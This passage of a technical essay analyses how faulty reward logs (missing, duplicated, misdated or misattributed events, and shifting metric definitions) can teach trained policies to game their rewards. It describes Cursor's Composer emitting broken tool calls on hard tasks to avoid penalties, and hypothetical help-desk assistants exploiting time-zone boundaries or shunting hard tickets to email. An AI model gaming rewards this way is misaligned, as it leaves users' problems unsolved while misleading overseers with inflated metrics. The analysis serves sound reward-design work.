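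On the MSN home page, missing data made the better version look worse. When a team increased the number of slides in a carousel of large images from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall. Dmitriev and colleagues trace this to a filter for bots, or automated visitors. Large sites need such filters because bots can account for 15 to 30% of their page views. This filter used the number of different actions a visitor took as one sign of a bot, and the extra slides made some readers so active that it removed them. After the team adjusted the filter, the experiment showed a large increase in engagement. A count of users had revealed the problem, because the group with 16 slides was smaller than it should have been. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* notes that "missing users are rarely just some users" and are often those whom the change affected most. A policy trained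 on the filtered log would have learned to keep readers active, but not so active that they were filtered out.

In all of these cases, people were choosing between variants, not training a model. The cases show that a product change can accidentally alter the drop rate, and that the effect can be larger than that of a real improvement. They do not show a policy learning to exploit the loss. The experimenters also investigated because the results made no sense to them, such as a notification appearing to affect phone calls. A training loop has no step at which someone would question such a result.

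### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's coding model, Composer, works through tool calls, which are structured commands that read a file or run a program. During training, Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, meaning one that could not run. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, but that happened because of how the reward was defined, not because data was missing.

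Even a model with only two actions produces the pattern of broken calls that Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. On each task, the policy either makes a normal attempt or emits a broken call. An attempt earns 1 if the user keeps the work and −1 if they reject it. On a hard task, where 20% of attempts succeed, an attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. The policy emits a broken call with small probability *p*, and Cursor's rule deletes those examples, so they never contribute to an update.

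The attempts still contribute to the update, and because most of them fail, the average update makes attempts less likely. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the broken call becomes more likely. Without a baseline, a deleted example has the same effect as a reward of 0, so the push towards the broken call is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between 0 and −0.6. On an easy task, where 80% of attempts succeed, their average reward is +0.6 and there is an equally strong push towards attempts. The policy learns to emit broken calls only on tasks where fewer than half of its attempts succeed, which matches what Cursor observed.

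The broken call can become more likely without the policy sampling it, so it avoids the slow start of other rare behaviours. Failed attempts are common, and in a realistic model with many possible actions, they raise the probability of every alternative a little. Most alternatives then earn bad rewards of their own and become less likely again, but the broken call never gets a bad reward.

Replacing the penalty with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure can still push the system towards broken calls, because the push depends on the sign of the reward after the baseline is subtracted. Without a baseline, an attempt on a hard task would average 0.2, and the push would disappear. In the simplest version, which RLHF Book sets out in code, the baseline is the average reward of the whole batch. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the batch averages 0.5, so attempts on hard tasks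 average −0.3 after subtraction, and the push returns at half its former strength.

Subtracting a baseline for each task removes the push toward broken calls. Suppose the company collects several answers to the same task, deletes those with broken calls and subtracts the average reward of the rest. The adjusted rewards of the remaining answers then add up to zero, however hard the task is. Training still moves probability from bad answers to good ones, but the remaining answers as a group lose none, so none moves to the broken call. This baseline also doesn't push against broken calls, so a policy that already makes them would not learn to stop.

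Cursor has not published the exact algorithm behind its real-time training, so nobody outside the company can check which baseline it used. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers training on simulated tasks. There, the model attempts each problem a fixed number of times, and a baseline for each task is easy to compute from those attempts. In live training, a user normally gets one answer to a request, so a baseline for each task would probably have to come from a prediction of how well the model usually does on similar requests.

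In the two-action model, Cursor's fix of scoring a broken call −1 works. An attempt on a hard task averages −0.6, so training makes broken calls less likely. Keeping the broken calls but scoring them 0 would have left the update unchanged. Even with the fix, the model has nothing to gain by trying a task where every attempt fails, because those attempts also average −1.

### Answers that hit the length limit

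Engineers who train language models face the same choice with answers that are cut off at the maximum length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, points out that such an answer can receive a reward of zero even though its reasoning was sound. Some teams therefore mask these answers, leaving them out of the update.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested masking on coding models in controlled runs. The more cut-off answers they masked, the faster answers grew and the closer their length came to the limit. Masking only 30% of the eligible answers made length grow about as fast as masking all of them, so losing only some of the answers can have nearly the full effect. With complete masking, performance rose quickly and then dropped. They got the best results by masking only some of the cut-off answers,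 chosen from those that had not started to become repetitive.

The two-action model explains only part of this. Li and colleagues leave masked answers out of the update but include their zeros in the baseline. Those zeros lower the baseline, so finished answers get a small positive push on average, which should favour finishing. Answers still grew longer, probably because longer reasoning solves more problems and masking removes the penalty that would otherwise stop the growth at the limit.

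Other teams have reached different conclusions about masking. Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model covered in the survey, was trained without masking after a test. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small trials for Composer 2 and also left it out, citing earlier work in which masking made answers grow too quickly. However, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that masking improved accuracy and clarity on tasks that need short or medium answers but did little for tasks that need very long ones. The effect evidently depends on why answers run long. If most of the cut-off answers are endless repetition, deleting them does little harm.

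These teams deleted the examples on purpose, but a logging system can do the same by accident, for instance by rejecting records above a certain size. At the invented help desk, the longest conversations would then never reach the log, and nothing would discourage the assistant from dragging out a conversation that was going badly.

### Learning to avoid the logged data

A company can also train on old logs without deploying each new version of the policy. To estimate how well a new policy would have done, it again divides each reward by the logged probability of the action (the propensity), then multiplies by the new policy's probability of that action. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) showed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that learning from this estimate can fail even when the log is complete, and that how it fails depends on the sign of the reward.

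In one example, there are *k* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the old policy picks outputs at random. The correct output has a loss of −2 and every other output a loss of −1, where lower is better. Suppose *k* = 100 and the log is short enough that no input occurs twice. A policy that repeats every logged output then has an estimated loss of −100 or lower, because the old policy chose each output with a probability of 1 in 100 and each loss is therefore multiplied by 100. The best possible policy achieves only −2, and nearly all the repeated outputs are wrong.

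Adding 2 to every loss reverses the failure, though it should make no difference. Correct outputs now have a loss of 0 and wrong ones a loss of 1. A policy that always picks an output the log does not contain for that input gives every logged example a weight of zero, so its estimated loss is 0, the same as that of a perfect policy. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*. Learning selects policies that over-represent the logged data when losses are negative and policies that avoid it when losses are positive. Composer's broken calls fit the positive case, since an action that leaves no record counts as 0, which is better than a penalty.

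The problem is visible in the weights, which are ratios of the new probability to the old one and should average 1 for any fixed policy. In the example, they average 100 for the policy that copies the log and 0 for the one that avoids it. The correction, called self-normalisation, divides the estimate by this average. The copying policy then gets the plain average of the logged losses, about −1 on the original scale. The avoiding policy's estimate becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined instead of perfect. In tests on several classification problems, an algorithm with this correction consistently beat the conventional one.

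Self-normalisation assumes that the old policy gave every action some chance of being chosen and that the log holds the correct probabilities. The editors' overrides at MSN violated the second condition. The self-normalised estimate also has a small bias, which vanishes as data accumulates. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues for a different correction, which subtracts a term with a known average instead of dividing by such a term.

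Self-normalisation can also undo some logging losses. Suppose the old assistant sent steps and links equally often, and the log then lost 30% of the link tickets. For a policy that always sends links, the weights of the remaining tickets average 0.82. The unadjusted estimate of its success rate is 0.41, and dividing by 0.82 restores the true 0.50. This works because whether a link ticket was lost did not depend on its outcome. If the lost tickets were mostly failures, the remaining ones would contain too large a share of successes, and the division would not correct this.

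### Rewards that go missing because of their value

Data is *missing not at random* when the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else in the record. Wei and colleagues developed a method for estimating a policy's performance from old logs whose rewards are missing in this way. It relies on what happened next, which the log often contains even when the reward is absent.

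At the help desk, the next event could be whether the customer logs in the following day, which the login server records separately. Suppose 90% of customers whose problem was solved log in, and 20% of the others log in on an old device. From tickets with known outcomes, the method learns a *bridge function*, which assigns each next event a value so that the values average 1 over solved tickets and 0 over unsolved ones. Here the values are 8/7 for a login and −2/7 for no login.

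Suppose 50 of 100 link tickets were solved. The log loses the outcomes of 10 solved and 30 unsolved tickets, so the success rate among the remaining tickets is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Among the 40 tickets without an outcome, 15 customers log in and 25 do not. The bridge function assigns these tickets a total of 15 × 8/7 − 25 × 2/7 = 10 successes. Adding the 40 known successes gives 50 out of 100, which is correct. The method does not require knowing why the outcomes went missing.

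The method has strict conditions. Given the situation, the action and the true reward, the next event must not depend on whether the reward was logged. This condition would fail if employees phoned every customer whose outcome was missing and helped them log in. The next event must also distinguish the possible rewards. Whether a customer logs in can distinguish two reward values but not three. Finally, each combination of situation, action and reward must have some chance of reaching the log.

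In simulations with 20 to 80% of rewards missing, the method had a smaller error at every sample size than methods that ignored the missing rewards, reweighted the remaining ones, predicted the missing ones from the rest, or reshaped the rewards. Wei and colleagues also used records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Those rewards were complete, so the researchers removed some by a rule they chose and compared each method's estimates with the result from the full data. Their method again came closest, and the other methods' errors grew as more rewards were removed. Because the rule was their own, the test can't show whether losses in a real log would meet the conditions, and they list unobserved influences on missingness as a limitation. Cursor's original rule would have failed the last condition, because it removed every example with a broken call and left no data for estimating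 the reward for one.

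## Events counted twice, dated wrongly or joined to the wrong action

Software can protect events from loss by sending them again, but some then arrive twice. According to the project wiki of Apache Kafka, a widely used system that carries messages between programs, a sender that meets a network error can't determine whether its message reached the log before the connection failed. It can retry and risk a duplicate, or give up and declare the message lost. According to Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, Kafka by default ensures that each message arrives at least once. Messages can also be processed twice if the receiving program crashes after processing them but before saving its place in the log, because its replacement starts from the old place.

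Phones often resend data because they lose their connections. Twilio's *Delivering billions of messages exactly once* (2017) gives the example of a bus passenger booking a hotel room when the bus enters a tunnel. The app has already uploaded its usage data, but the server's response never reaches the phone, so the app sends the data again. Duplicates made up about 0.6% of the events that Segment, Twilio's data-collection service, received over four weeks.

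Recording code can also run twice for one action. Many advertisers report sales to Google with a tag, a piece of code on the order confirmation page. Google warns in *Use a transaction ID to minimize duplicate conversions* that the tag may fire again and count a second sale when a customer reloads or returns to the page. A shop that installs two tags by mistake can count every sale twice, and Google warns on another help page that this can cause problems with ad optimization. Kafka can number a sender's messages and discard any message whose number it has already stored, but this doesn't prevent these duplicates, because the second firing creates a new message.

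### How deduplication fails in both directions

A repeat survives deduplication if it arrives after the time limit, which varies widely between services. RudderStack, which passes event data between companies' systems, checks the previous seven days. Meta checks the previous 48 hours, but selected partners can choose 28 days for purchases, according to its *Conversions API End-to-End Implementation*. Segment now guarantees at least 24 hours and in practice keeps about 170 days, according to Twilio. Its 2017 design capped the size of the stored list but not its age, so a surge in traffic could shorten the limit. An engineer received an alert if it fell below a day.

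A repeat is also counted if its identifier differs from the original's. Google warns that an extra space or a different prefix in the identifier is enough to stop it from matching a sale in a shop's own records with the same sale reported by the tag. Meta's *Handling Duplicate Pixel and Conversions API Events* describes a fallback method that matches events by customer when they lack an event identifier. This method keeps both copies if both come from the browser, or if the server's copy arrives before the browser's.

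The opposite error is to count two real events as one. If two users' events carry the same identifier, RudderStack processes the first and drops the second. Google lists identifiers that advertisers have sent by mistake, including the text "thank_you", a price, and the name of a variable that the website failed to fill in. If every sale carries the same identifier, Google Ads may count only the first, which makes the total too low. Or it may detect that many customers share one identifier and skip deduplication, so that repeats are counted and the total is too high.

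At the invented help desk, the log would merge "resolved" events if it identified them by customer and date. If a customer had two problems solved on one day, the log would record only one resolution, and the second ticket would earn 0 whatever the assistant replied. The assistant would learn nothing from such tickets, but training would not favour any reply on them either.

### What a duplicate is worth in training

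The effect of a duplicate that isn't removed depends on how the system combines the records for one action. Under the help desk's original rule, which checks only whether the ticket is resolved after seven days, a second "resolved" event changes nothing. If a company instead adds up the events, it rewards the action twice. Microsoft's Personalizer, a service scheduled for retirement in October 2026, learned which content to show each user. According to its manual, *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, it could either sum all the rewards for one decision or keep only the earliest.

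Suppose the help desk calculates reward by adding up "resolved" events. Written steps solve 60% of login tickets and produce no duplicate events. Links solve 50%, but a link takes the customer away from the chat, and the page reloads when they return. In 30% of successes, the reload logs "resolved" a second time. The average reward is then 0.50 × 1.30 = 0.65 for links and 0.60 for steps, so training moves the assistant towards links. This happens whenever more than 20% of links' successes produce a duplicate, because 0.50 × 1.20 = 0.60.

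Duplicates multiply real successes, so a reply that never solves anything gains nothing from them. Even if the log counted every success of one reply twice, that reply would still have to solve more than 30% of tickets to beat steps. If the log duplicated 30% of successes for both kinds of reply, steps would still lead by 0.78 to 0.65. But a small average duplicate rate, like Segment's 0.6%, can include a much higher rate for some actions. If one action in ten produced all the duplicates, its rate would be about 6%, enough for a reply that solves 57% of tickets to overtake one that solves 60%.

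Keeping only the earliest reward prevents double counting, but it also discards corrections. If a customer presses "Solved" and reopens the ticket an hour later because the fix has failed, the penalty never reaches training, so the system can earn the reward with a fix that lasts only until the customer presses the button.

A duplicate may instead enter the data as an additional training example. Without a baseline, this has the same effect as a doubled reward. With a baseline *b*, each extra success adds 1 − *b* instead of 1, so the duplicates add 0.15 × (1 − *b*) per link ticket. Steps are really better by 0.10, so training favors links only if *b* is below one third. With a baseline close to the usual reward of 0.6, training would still favor steps, although the log would still contain the duplicates.

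### Conversion counts in automated ad bidding

Google's Smart Bidding, an advertising optimizer, trains on such counts. *About Smart Bidding* describes it as a set of bidding strategies that use machine learning to set a bid in every auction for an advertising slot. The strategies aim for *conversions*, the actions an advertiser values, such as purchases or enquiries. Conversion rates help to determine the bids, according to Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021).

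In a simplified example of double counting, an advertiser will pay up to $20 per sale, so a click is worth $20 times the chance that it leads to a sale. Clicks from one search term lead to a sale 5% of the time and are worth $1.00 each, while clicks from a second term lead to a sale 4% of the time and are worth $0.80. If the log records half of the second term's sales twice, that term's sale rate appears to be 6%, and the system values its clicks at $1.20.

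In bidding, even a uniform fault does harm. If the log counted half of all sales twice, the two terms would appear to be worth $1.50 and $1.20. Their order would be right, but the advertiser would pay up to $30 per real sale. The help desk has to send some reply, so a fault that scales the rewards of all replies equally doesn't change its choice. A bidder can also decline to bid, which earns nothing however many sales are duplicated. Uniform duplication therefore systematically leads the bidder to buy too many clicks.

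*Please don't make this tracking mistake*, by the consultant Nils Rooijmans, describes one such case. The team had forgotten to add unique transaction identifiers, and many buyers visited the thank-you page a second time. Google Ads showed a repeat rate of 1.50 for purchases that had happened once. Google's *About conversion counting options* defines the repeat rate as the count of all conversions divided by the count with at most one per click, so a third of the logged conversions were repeats. Rooijmans blames faulty bids for the Google Ads account's poor results, but his evidence is an anecdote, with no test that separates the tracking error from other causes.

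Choosing whether to count every conversion or only one per click creates a similar risk without any broken code. Google recommends counting every sale but only one enquiry, or lead, per click, because a person who sends the same form three times is still one potential customer. The default for website actions is to count every one. In *Google Says Count a Lead Once*, Ivitskiy (2026) examined one advertising agency's accounts and found that 285 of the 558 lead actions feeding the column used for bidding (51.1%) counted every conversion. The data covered only the settings, so they can't show whether bidding moved towards people who send forms repeatedly.

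Google treats faulty counts as a problem for the optimizer. Its *About data exclusions* describes a tool that makes Smart Bidding ignore the clicks from a faulty period. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* includes a misplaced tag that produces inaccurate counts among the faults the tool is meant for. The advertiser must exclude the clicks that could have led to the affected conversions, so the exclusion must start before the fault. If uploads failed from October 15 to 18 and customers typically take five days to convert, the exclusion should run from October 10 to 18.

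Repairing the log afterwards can make things worse. Google generally advises against adding the correct conversions later, because this can directly affect bidding, and it tells advertisers not to remove an exclusion once they have applied it. If the fault affected a week or more of clicks, performance may fluctuate for one or two further conversion cycles. Another Google help page says a sudden increase in tag signals, like a sudden drop, can reduce how often an advertiser's ads appear. Google's guidance is good evidence that bidding reacts to faulty counts, but it does not report a case in which bidding learned to favour the clicks that produce duplicates.

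Some counting errors never reach the optimizer. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads overreported conversions due to bug* reports that a bug inflated conversion counts from November 11 to 20 for advertisers who did not credit each sale entirely to the last click. Google said that the bug did not affect Smart Bidding, its automated bidding system.

Facebook's *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016) shows how large such errors can become without looking absurd. Reach is the number of different people who see a page's posts. One dashboard calculated reach over seven and 28 days by adding up the daily figures, so a person who came back on five days counted five times. The corrected totals were 33% and 55% lower on average. A total that had to be cut by 55% had been more than twice the true figure. The bug had been live since May when Facebook disclosed it in November, and the company expected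 the fix to take a few more weeks. The graphs, daily figures and exported data were correct.

Facebook said that it did not bill clients on the affected numbers, and it did not mention any system that trained on them. If the faulty total had been used as a reward, it would have favoured pages that draw the same people back. A page that reached the same 1,000 people on each of seven days would have scored 7,000, ahead of a page that reached 5,000 different people once.

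### Events on the wrong date

An event logged once can still carry the wrong date, or a date that means something different from what the designers assumed. Suppose the help desk replaces its seven-day rule with one that counts a resolution unless the customer reopens the ticket on the same day. The software dates events in UTC, the international reference time. In winter, Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC, so the UTC date changes at 16:00 local time. If a ticket there closes at 15:55 and the customer reopens it at 16:10, the log shows 23:55 on one date and 00:10 on the next, so the resolution counts even though it lasted 15 minutes.

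A ticket that closes at 09:00 gets no such protection, because the customer has seven hours to cancel the resolution by reopening the ticket. In summer the time difference is seven hours and the boundary moves to 17:00, so the same afternoon reopening does cancel the resolution. The fault therefore changes twice a year without any change to the code. In Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, the boundary falls at 09:00, when many people start work.

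The assistant can exploit this boundary if one of its replies can fail after a delay. Suppose it can send a temporary login link, which 80% of customers mark as "Solved" at once. Half of these customers are locked out again three hours later and reopen the ticket, so the link solves only 40% of tickets for good, while a full account reset solves 60%. On winter tickets that arrive in Los Angeles between 13:00 and 16:00, the reopenings fall on the next UTC date, and the log shows 80% for the link. At other times they fall on the same date, and the log correctly shows 40%.

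If the policy's inputs include the time of day, training will favour temporary links during those three hours and resets for the rest of the day. Otherwise, the link earns on average 0.4 plus 0.4 times the share of tickets that arrive in those three hours, and it beats the reset when that share exceeds one half. Giving every ticket the same 24 hours after closing would remove the day boundary, whereas dividing days by local time would only move it to midnight.

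Systems also use different time zones. Meta's *Server Event Parameters* requires event times in GMT, while Google applies data exclusions in the time zone of the advertiser's account. If a developer sends Los Angeles time where the system expects GMT, every event appears eight hours too early in winter. When a customer presses "Solved" two hours after a reply, the press appears to come six hours before it, and a join that requires outcomes to follow actions will reject the event. A press ten hours after the reply still matches, with an apparent delay of two hours. The log would keep only the slow successes, so replies that work quickly would look like failures.

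### Join windows and quick rewards

The opposite bias, in favour of quick results, can arise even when every clock is right. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), who work on advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, express the share of clicks that convert within a short window as the share that convert within a long window, multiplied by the fraction of those conversions that arrive in the short one. A low short-window share can mean that conversions are rare or that they are slow, and short-window data can't separate the two.

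A common model of the delay is the exponential distribution. The fraction of outcomes that have arrived by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average delay. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) reports that the time people take to click on an advertisement also follows this distribution.

At the help desk, customers who receive written steps might take a day on average to confirm success, while customers who receive links take four hours. With a join window of one day, the log captures 63% of the successes from steps and nearly all of those from links. Steps therefore earn 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.38 and links earn 0.50. Steps move ahead only when the window exceeds about 1.8 days. The window must therefore be long enough for the slowest good action, as well as the same length for every action.

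The bias is stronger if training uses each outcome as soon as it arrives, because a success appears when the customer presses the button but a failure appears only when the window closes. Four hours after sending 100 replies of each kind, the log would hold about 32 successes for links, nine for steps and no failures for either. The failures would eventually correct this if the policy still faced the same choices when they arrived, but a news article, for example, may have left the page by then. The Decision Service avoided this bias by waiting the same length of time before using any outcome.

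Long windows can also leave a policy out of date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updates. On the first day, its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the second it was 46%, so MSN could not have waited a week for slow outcomes.

Kuaishou solves this by training two models. One learns from recent clicks after a short wait and predicts whether a click will lead to a conversion within the long window. The other learns from conversions as they arrive and predicts how long they take. Multiplying their predictions gives the expected share of clicks that convert in the short window, so the system doesn't treat a recent click without a conversion as a definite failure.

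The timing model also has to correct for the number and quality of past clicks, which affect how many conversions arrive today. After a surge in traffic yesterday, delays of one day will look unusually common. Kuaishou's system corrects for this by weighting past clicks by how many conversions it expected from them. The correction relies on accurate expected totals and on stable delays within each group of similar clicks, conditions that the production system only approximates. In an A/B test, the method raised conversions by 2.061% and revenue by 1.858%, and Kuaishou then deployed it to all traffic.

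The same difficulty arises in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) notes that when feedback is late, "the zeros are ambiguous", since a zero can be a failure or a success not yet reported. Its algorithm raises each option's estimated reward to allow for unreported successes, by an amount that shrinks as the option is tried more often. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) considers delays that depend on the reward itself. If failures are reported sooner than successes, the observed average is too low, and the best option can look worse than an inferior one while much of the feedback is missing.

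Personalizer logged rewards that arrived after its waiting time but did not learn from them. An analyst who added up the log would have counted successes that the policy never learned from, and the gap would have been largest for actions whose rewards took longest to arrive.

### Outcomes credited to the wrong action

If the help desk's "Solved" event has no key linking it to a reply, a programmer might credit it to the assistant's most recent message. Suppose the assistant sends written steps and, ten minutes later, asks whether they worked. The customer then presses "Solved", so the question earns the reward and the steps earn 0. Training makes such questions more common on tickets that are about to close, and it gives the assistant no information about which instructions solve problems.

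A missing label is less serious than a false one. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) analyses a learner whose reports omit the round they came from, depend on the reward, and may never arrive. Under Han's method, the loss from delay depends on how long the worse options take to deliver most of their reports (95% for an option 10 percentage points worse than the best, with the method's constant at 0.5). The learner does not need reports from the best option. The help desk's rule gives the learner a wrong label rather than no label, and waiting longer would not correct it.

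### Faults seeded into a day of MSN data

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of several such faults using real data. They took one day of logged decisions from MSN, kept them in time order, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They introduced one fault at a time into the training data, trained a policy on that data, and compared its estimated performance on the training data with its performance on the test data. With correct data, the gap never exceeded 5%.

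| Fault | What the researchers changed | Factor between predicted and test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay bias | Clicks on the two most popular articles came before the others | 1.3 (1.7 with a constant learning rate) |
| Wrong probabilities | Overrides replaced 10% of the chosen actions | 3.0 |
| Chosen action as an input | A new input was 1 for the chosen article and 0 for all others | 8.7 |
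| Modified input | Default values replaced browsing history in 20% of the data | 1.2 |
| Deleted input | Readers' demographic details were missing | 2.4 |

The researchers had encountered every fault in the table in their own data collection, except the delay bias, which they simulated. The modified input, for example, represents a reader's browsing history that another process updates after the decision but before training.

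The largest overestimate probably comes from dividing each reward by the probability that the logging system chose the action. A policy can learn to pick whichever article has a 1 in the input, so that it always agrees with the log. On average, its estimated click rate is then the sum of the click rates of all the available articles, not the rate of the one it would show. With ten equally popular articles, the estimate would be ten times too high. The policy that copied the log in Swaminathan and Joachims's example got its false score the same way. In live use, the input does not exist until after the decision, so the policy cannot use it.

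Agarwal and colleagues measured misestimation and did not observe a policy exploiting a fault. They trained each policy on a fixed log, so its choices could not produce more faulty records for the next round. The factors don't measure how many clicks MSN would have lost. If wrong probabilities inflated every article's estimate threefold, the prediction would be badly wrong, but the policy would still pick the right articles. A much smaller error that favoured one article could lose more clicks.

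## Metrics whose definition differs between teams or changes over time

Two teams can compute different values for "resolution rate" from the same log, even when every event has arrived once, on time and with the right key, because their definitions can differ in any of five parts. The event filter selects the relevant records, such as replies to login tickets. The numerator is what the metric adds up, such as tickets that customers marked as "Solved", and the denominator is what it divides by, such as all tickets the assistant answered. The time window sets how long after the reply an event still counts. Exclusions remove cases the team considers irrelevant, such as spam.

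### Two honest answers for "resolved"

Suppose 1,000 customers write to the invented help desk. After the assistant's last message, 420 press "Solved", 250 say nothing more, 280 write back that the problem persists, and 50 never answer a clarifying question. To measure how much work the assistant saves, the support manager counts silence after an answer as a resolution and excludes the 50 abandoned conversations, which gives 670 out of 950, or 71%. To measure customer satisfaction, the product team counts only presses of "Solved" and includes all conversations, which gives 42%. If the assistant actually solved the problem for everyone who pressed "Solved", 150 of the silent customers, and nobody else, the true rate is 57%.

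Companies that sell support software make the same choices. Intercom charges $0.99 for each successful outcome of its support agent, Fin. Under Fin's pricing rules, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms the answer or goes silent for 24 hours after it. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human. If the customer returns for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution. A conversation in which the customer asks for a person normally counts as unresolved. However, if the business has switched on a setting that collects information first, and the customer then goes quiet, the conversation still counts as resolved, according to Sher's Intercom help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

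Its competitor Zendesk has used a 72-hour window and an AI check that the reply was relevant. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported checking 100 tickets and finding that about 30% had not really been resolved automatically. This is one company's count, but it shows how far a plausible definition can be from the true outcome.

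A metric's definition can also change while its name stays the same. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the numerator of the automated resolution rate once included only "verified" resolutions, those with extra signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Since May 18, 2026, it has also included "contained" resolutions, in which the AI agent handled the request without human involvement or follow-up, while the denominator has stayed the same. A business with 450 verified and 250 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 45% to 70% without any change in service. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions. It is also converting up to two years of past conversations to the new categories, so old figures copied into a training set would no longer match the dashboard.

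Time measures have the same problem. GitLab's *Metrics definitions* gives the example of a ticket that opened at 9:00 on a Monday and closed at 14:30 on the Wednesday. It lists 53.5 hours for total resolution time, 41 hours for the customer's wait and 13.5 hours for the agent's work. The last two figures appear to be too high. The 41 hours exclude the 18 hours that support spent waiting for the customer, but together they make 59 hours, which is longer than the ticket was open.

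Companies have begun to train models on such metrics. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had built reinforcement learning systems for Fin's model, Apex 1.0, that are "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Intercom also judges the model by its resolution rate, which rose from 68% to 75% at one large gaming customer. This evidence doesn't show that the model has exploited the metric's definition.

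### How the gap becomes reward

A policy can gain reward from a difference between two definitions only if it can affect which definition applies. Suppose the help desk has two queues. The chat queue counts a ticket as resolved only if the customer presses "Solved", while the email queue counts it as resolved unless the customer writes again. The assistant can answer in chat, or it can tell the customer to continue by email, where a standard reply solves fewer problems.

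Suppose also that in chat, 90% of customers with a solved problem press the button and nobody else does, and that half of the customers whose problem isn't solved by email give up without writing again.

| | Chat queue | Email queue |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets, problem solved | 90% | 50% |
| Easy tickets, logged as resolved | 81% | 75% |
| Hard tickets, problem solved | 20% | 10% |
| Hard tickets, logged as resolved | 18% | 55% |

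The assistant learns in training to keep the easy tickets and send the hard ones to email. If half the tickets are hard, the logged resolution rate rises from 49.5% to 68% while the share of problems solved falls from 55% to 50%, even though each queue applies its own rule correctly to every ticket.

The system moves hard tickets to email first because an honest reply to them earns so little reward. Even if email never solved a hard ticket, sending it there would earn more reward as long as more than 18% of customers silently gave up. For easy tickets, more than 81% would have to do so.

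The assistant would gain nothing from the gap between the two definitions if a fixed rule chose the queue and the assistant could not influence the result. But if the rule sorts tickets by subject, for instance, the assistant may affect the result by describing a login problem as a billing question.

### The policy as an undeclared consumer

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how such dependencies arise between teams. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that a quick solution creates. Based on experience at Google, the paper argues that machine-learning systems accumulate extra debt because their behavior depends on data as well as code. It reports no experiments and mostly discusses model inputs and outputs, but its argument extends naturally to rewards.

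An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses another system's output without that system's owner knowing. Suppose the support team publishes a daily table of resolved tickets for its monthly report. An engineer who needs a reward finds the table and trains the assistant on it. The support team doesn't know this, so it doesn't warn the engineer before changing what "resolved" means. Sculley and colleagues observe that, without barriers such as access restrictions, engineers will use the most convenient signal, especially under deadline pressure.

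The paper's best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with many inputs, for example, a shift in the values of one input can change the weight the model gives to all the others. The same happens when an assistant is trained on the support team's table. If the team starts counting silence as success on refund tickets, it may regard this as a local change, but the assistant learns to end refund conversations with a sentence that discourages further questions. Because the assistant uses the same parameters for other topics, the sentence may also appear in replies about logins, where the definition hasn't changed.

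*Unstable data dependencies* are signals that change over time, either because they come from another model that updates or because a different team owns them. Zendesk's verified resolutions depend on both Zendesk's rules and its own automated evaluation, so changes to either would affect a policy trained on them as reward. Sculley and colleagues note that even a correction can do harm, because a model may have adapted to the faulty signal. Suppose the support team's table has long missed presses of "Solved" on phones, and the assistant has learned to tell phone customers to confirm from a computer. After the team repairs the table, this advice no longer increases reward, but it doesn't reduce reward either if customers follow it, so training creates no pressure to remove it. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen, versioned copy of the signal until somebody has checked the new one,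 though this means using stale data and maintaining several versions.

In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. One model may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so improving either one changes what users click in both. At the help desk, a second model could send tickets to the queue with the highest resolution rate. It would favour the email queue, where a customer's silence counts as a resolution. The assistant would then train on more tickets from that queue and learn to end conversations, which would raise the queue's resolution rate and attract more tickets. The assistant's team and the routing team would both see their metric improve, though neither would have declared that its system uses a number the other helps to produce.

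### Two cases of drift and error

TrackRevenue, a company that used the Decision Service to choose landing pages for advertisements inside apps, changed how it collected click statistics over time. Its existing policy relied on these statistics, which gave older clicks less weight. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce them consistently in their own learning software, partly because the method had changed and they had learned its details at different points. A different weighting can change a page's score. If a page had 100 clicks yesterday and ten today, its score is 60 when yesterday's clicks count half and 100 when they count 90%. The statistics were an input to the policy rather than its reward, so this case shows how hard it is to recover another team's definition, but it doesn't show a policy exploiting one.

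Facebook overstated the average time people spent watching videos. According to MarTech's *Facebook acknowledges discrepancy that had overstated a video view metric*, the company meant to divide the total time spent watching a video by the number of people who played it, but its software divided by the number of "views", which are plays of three seconds or more. Fortune (2016) reported that the figure had been wrong for more than two years when Facebook admitted the error that September.

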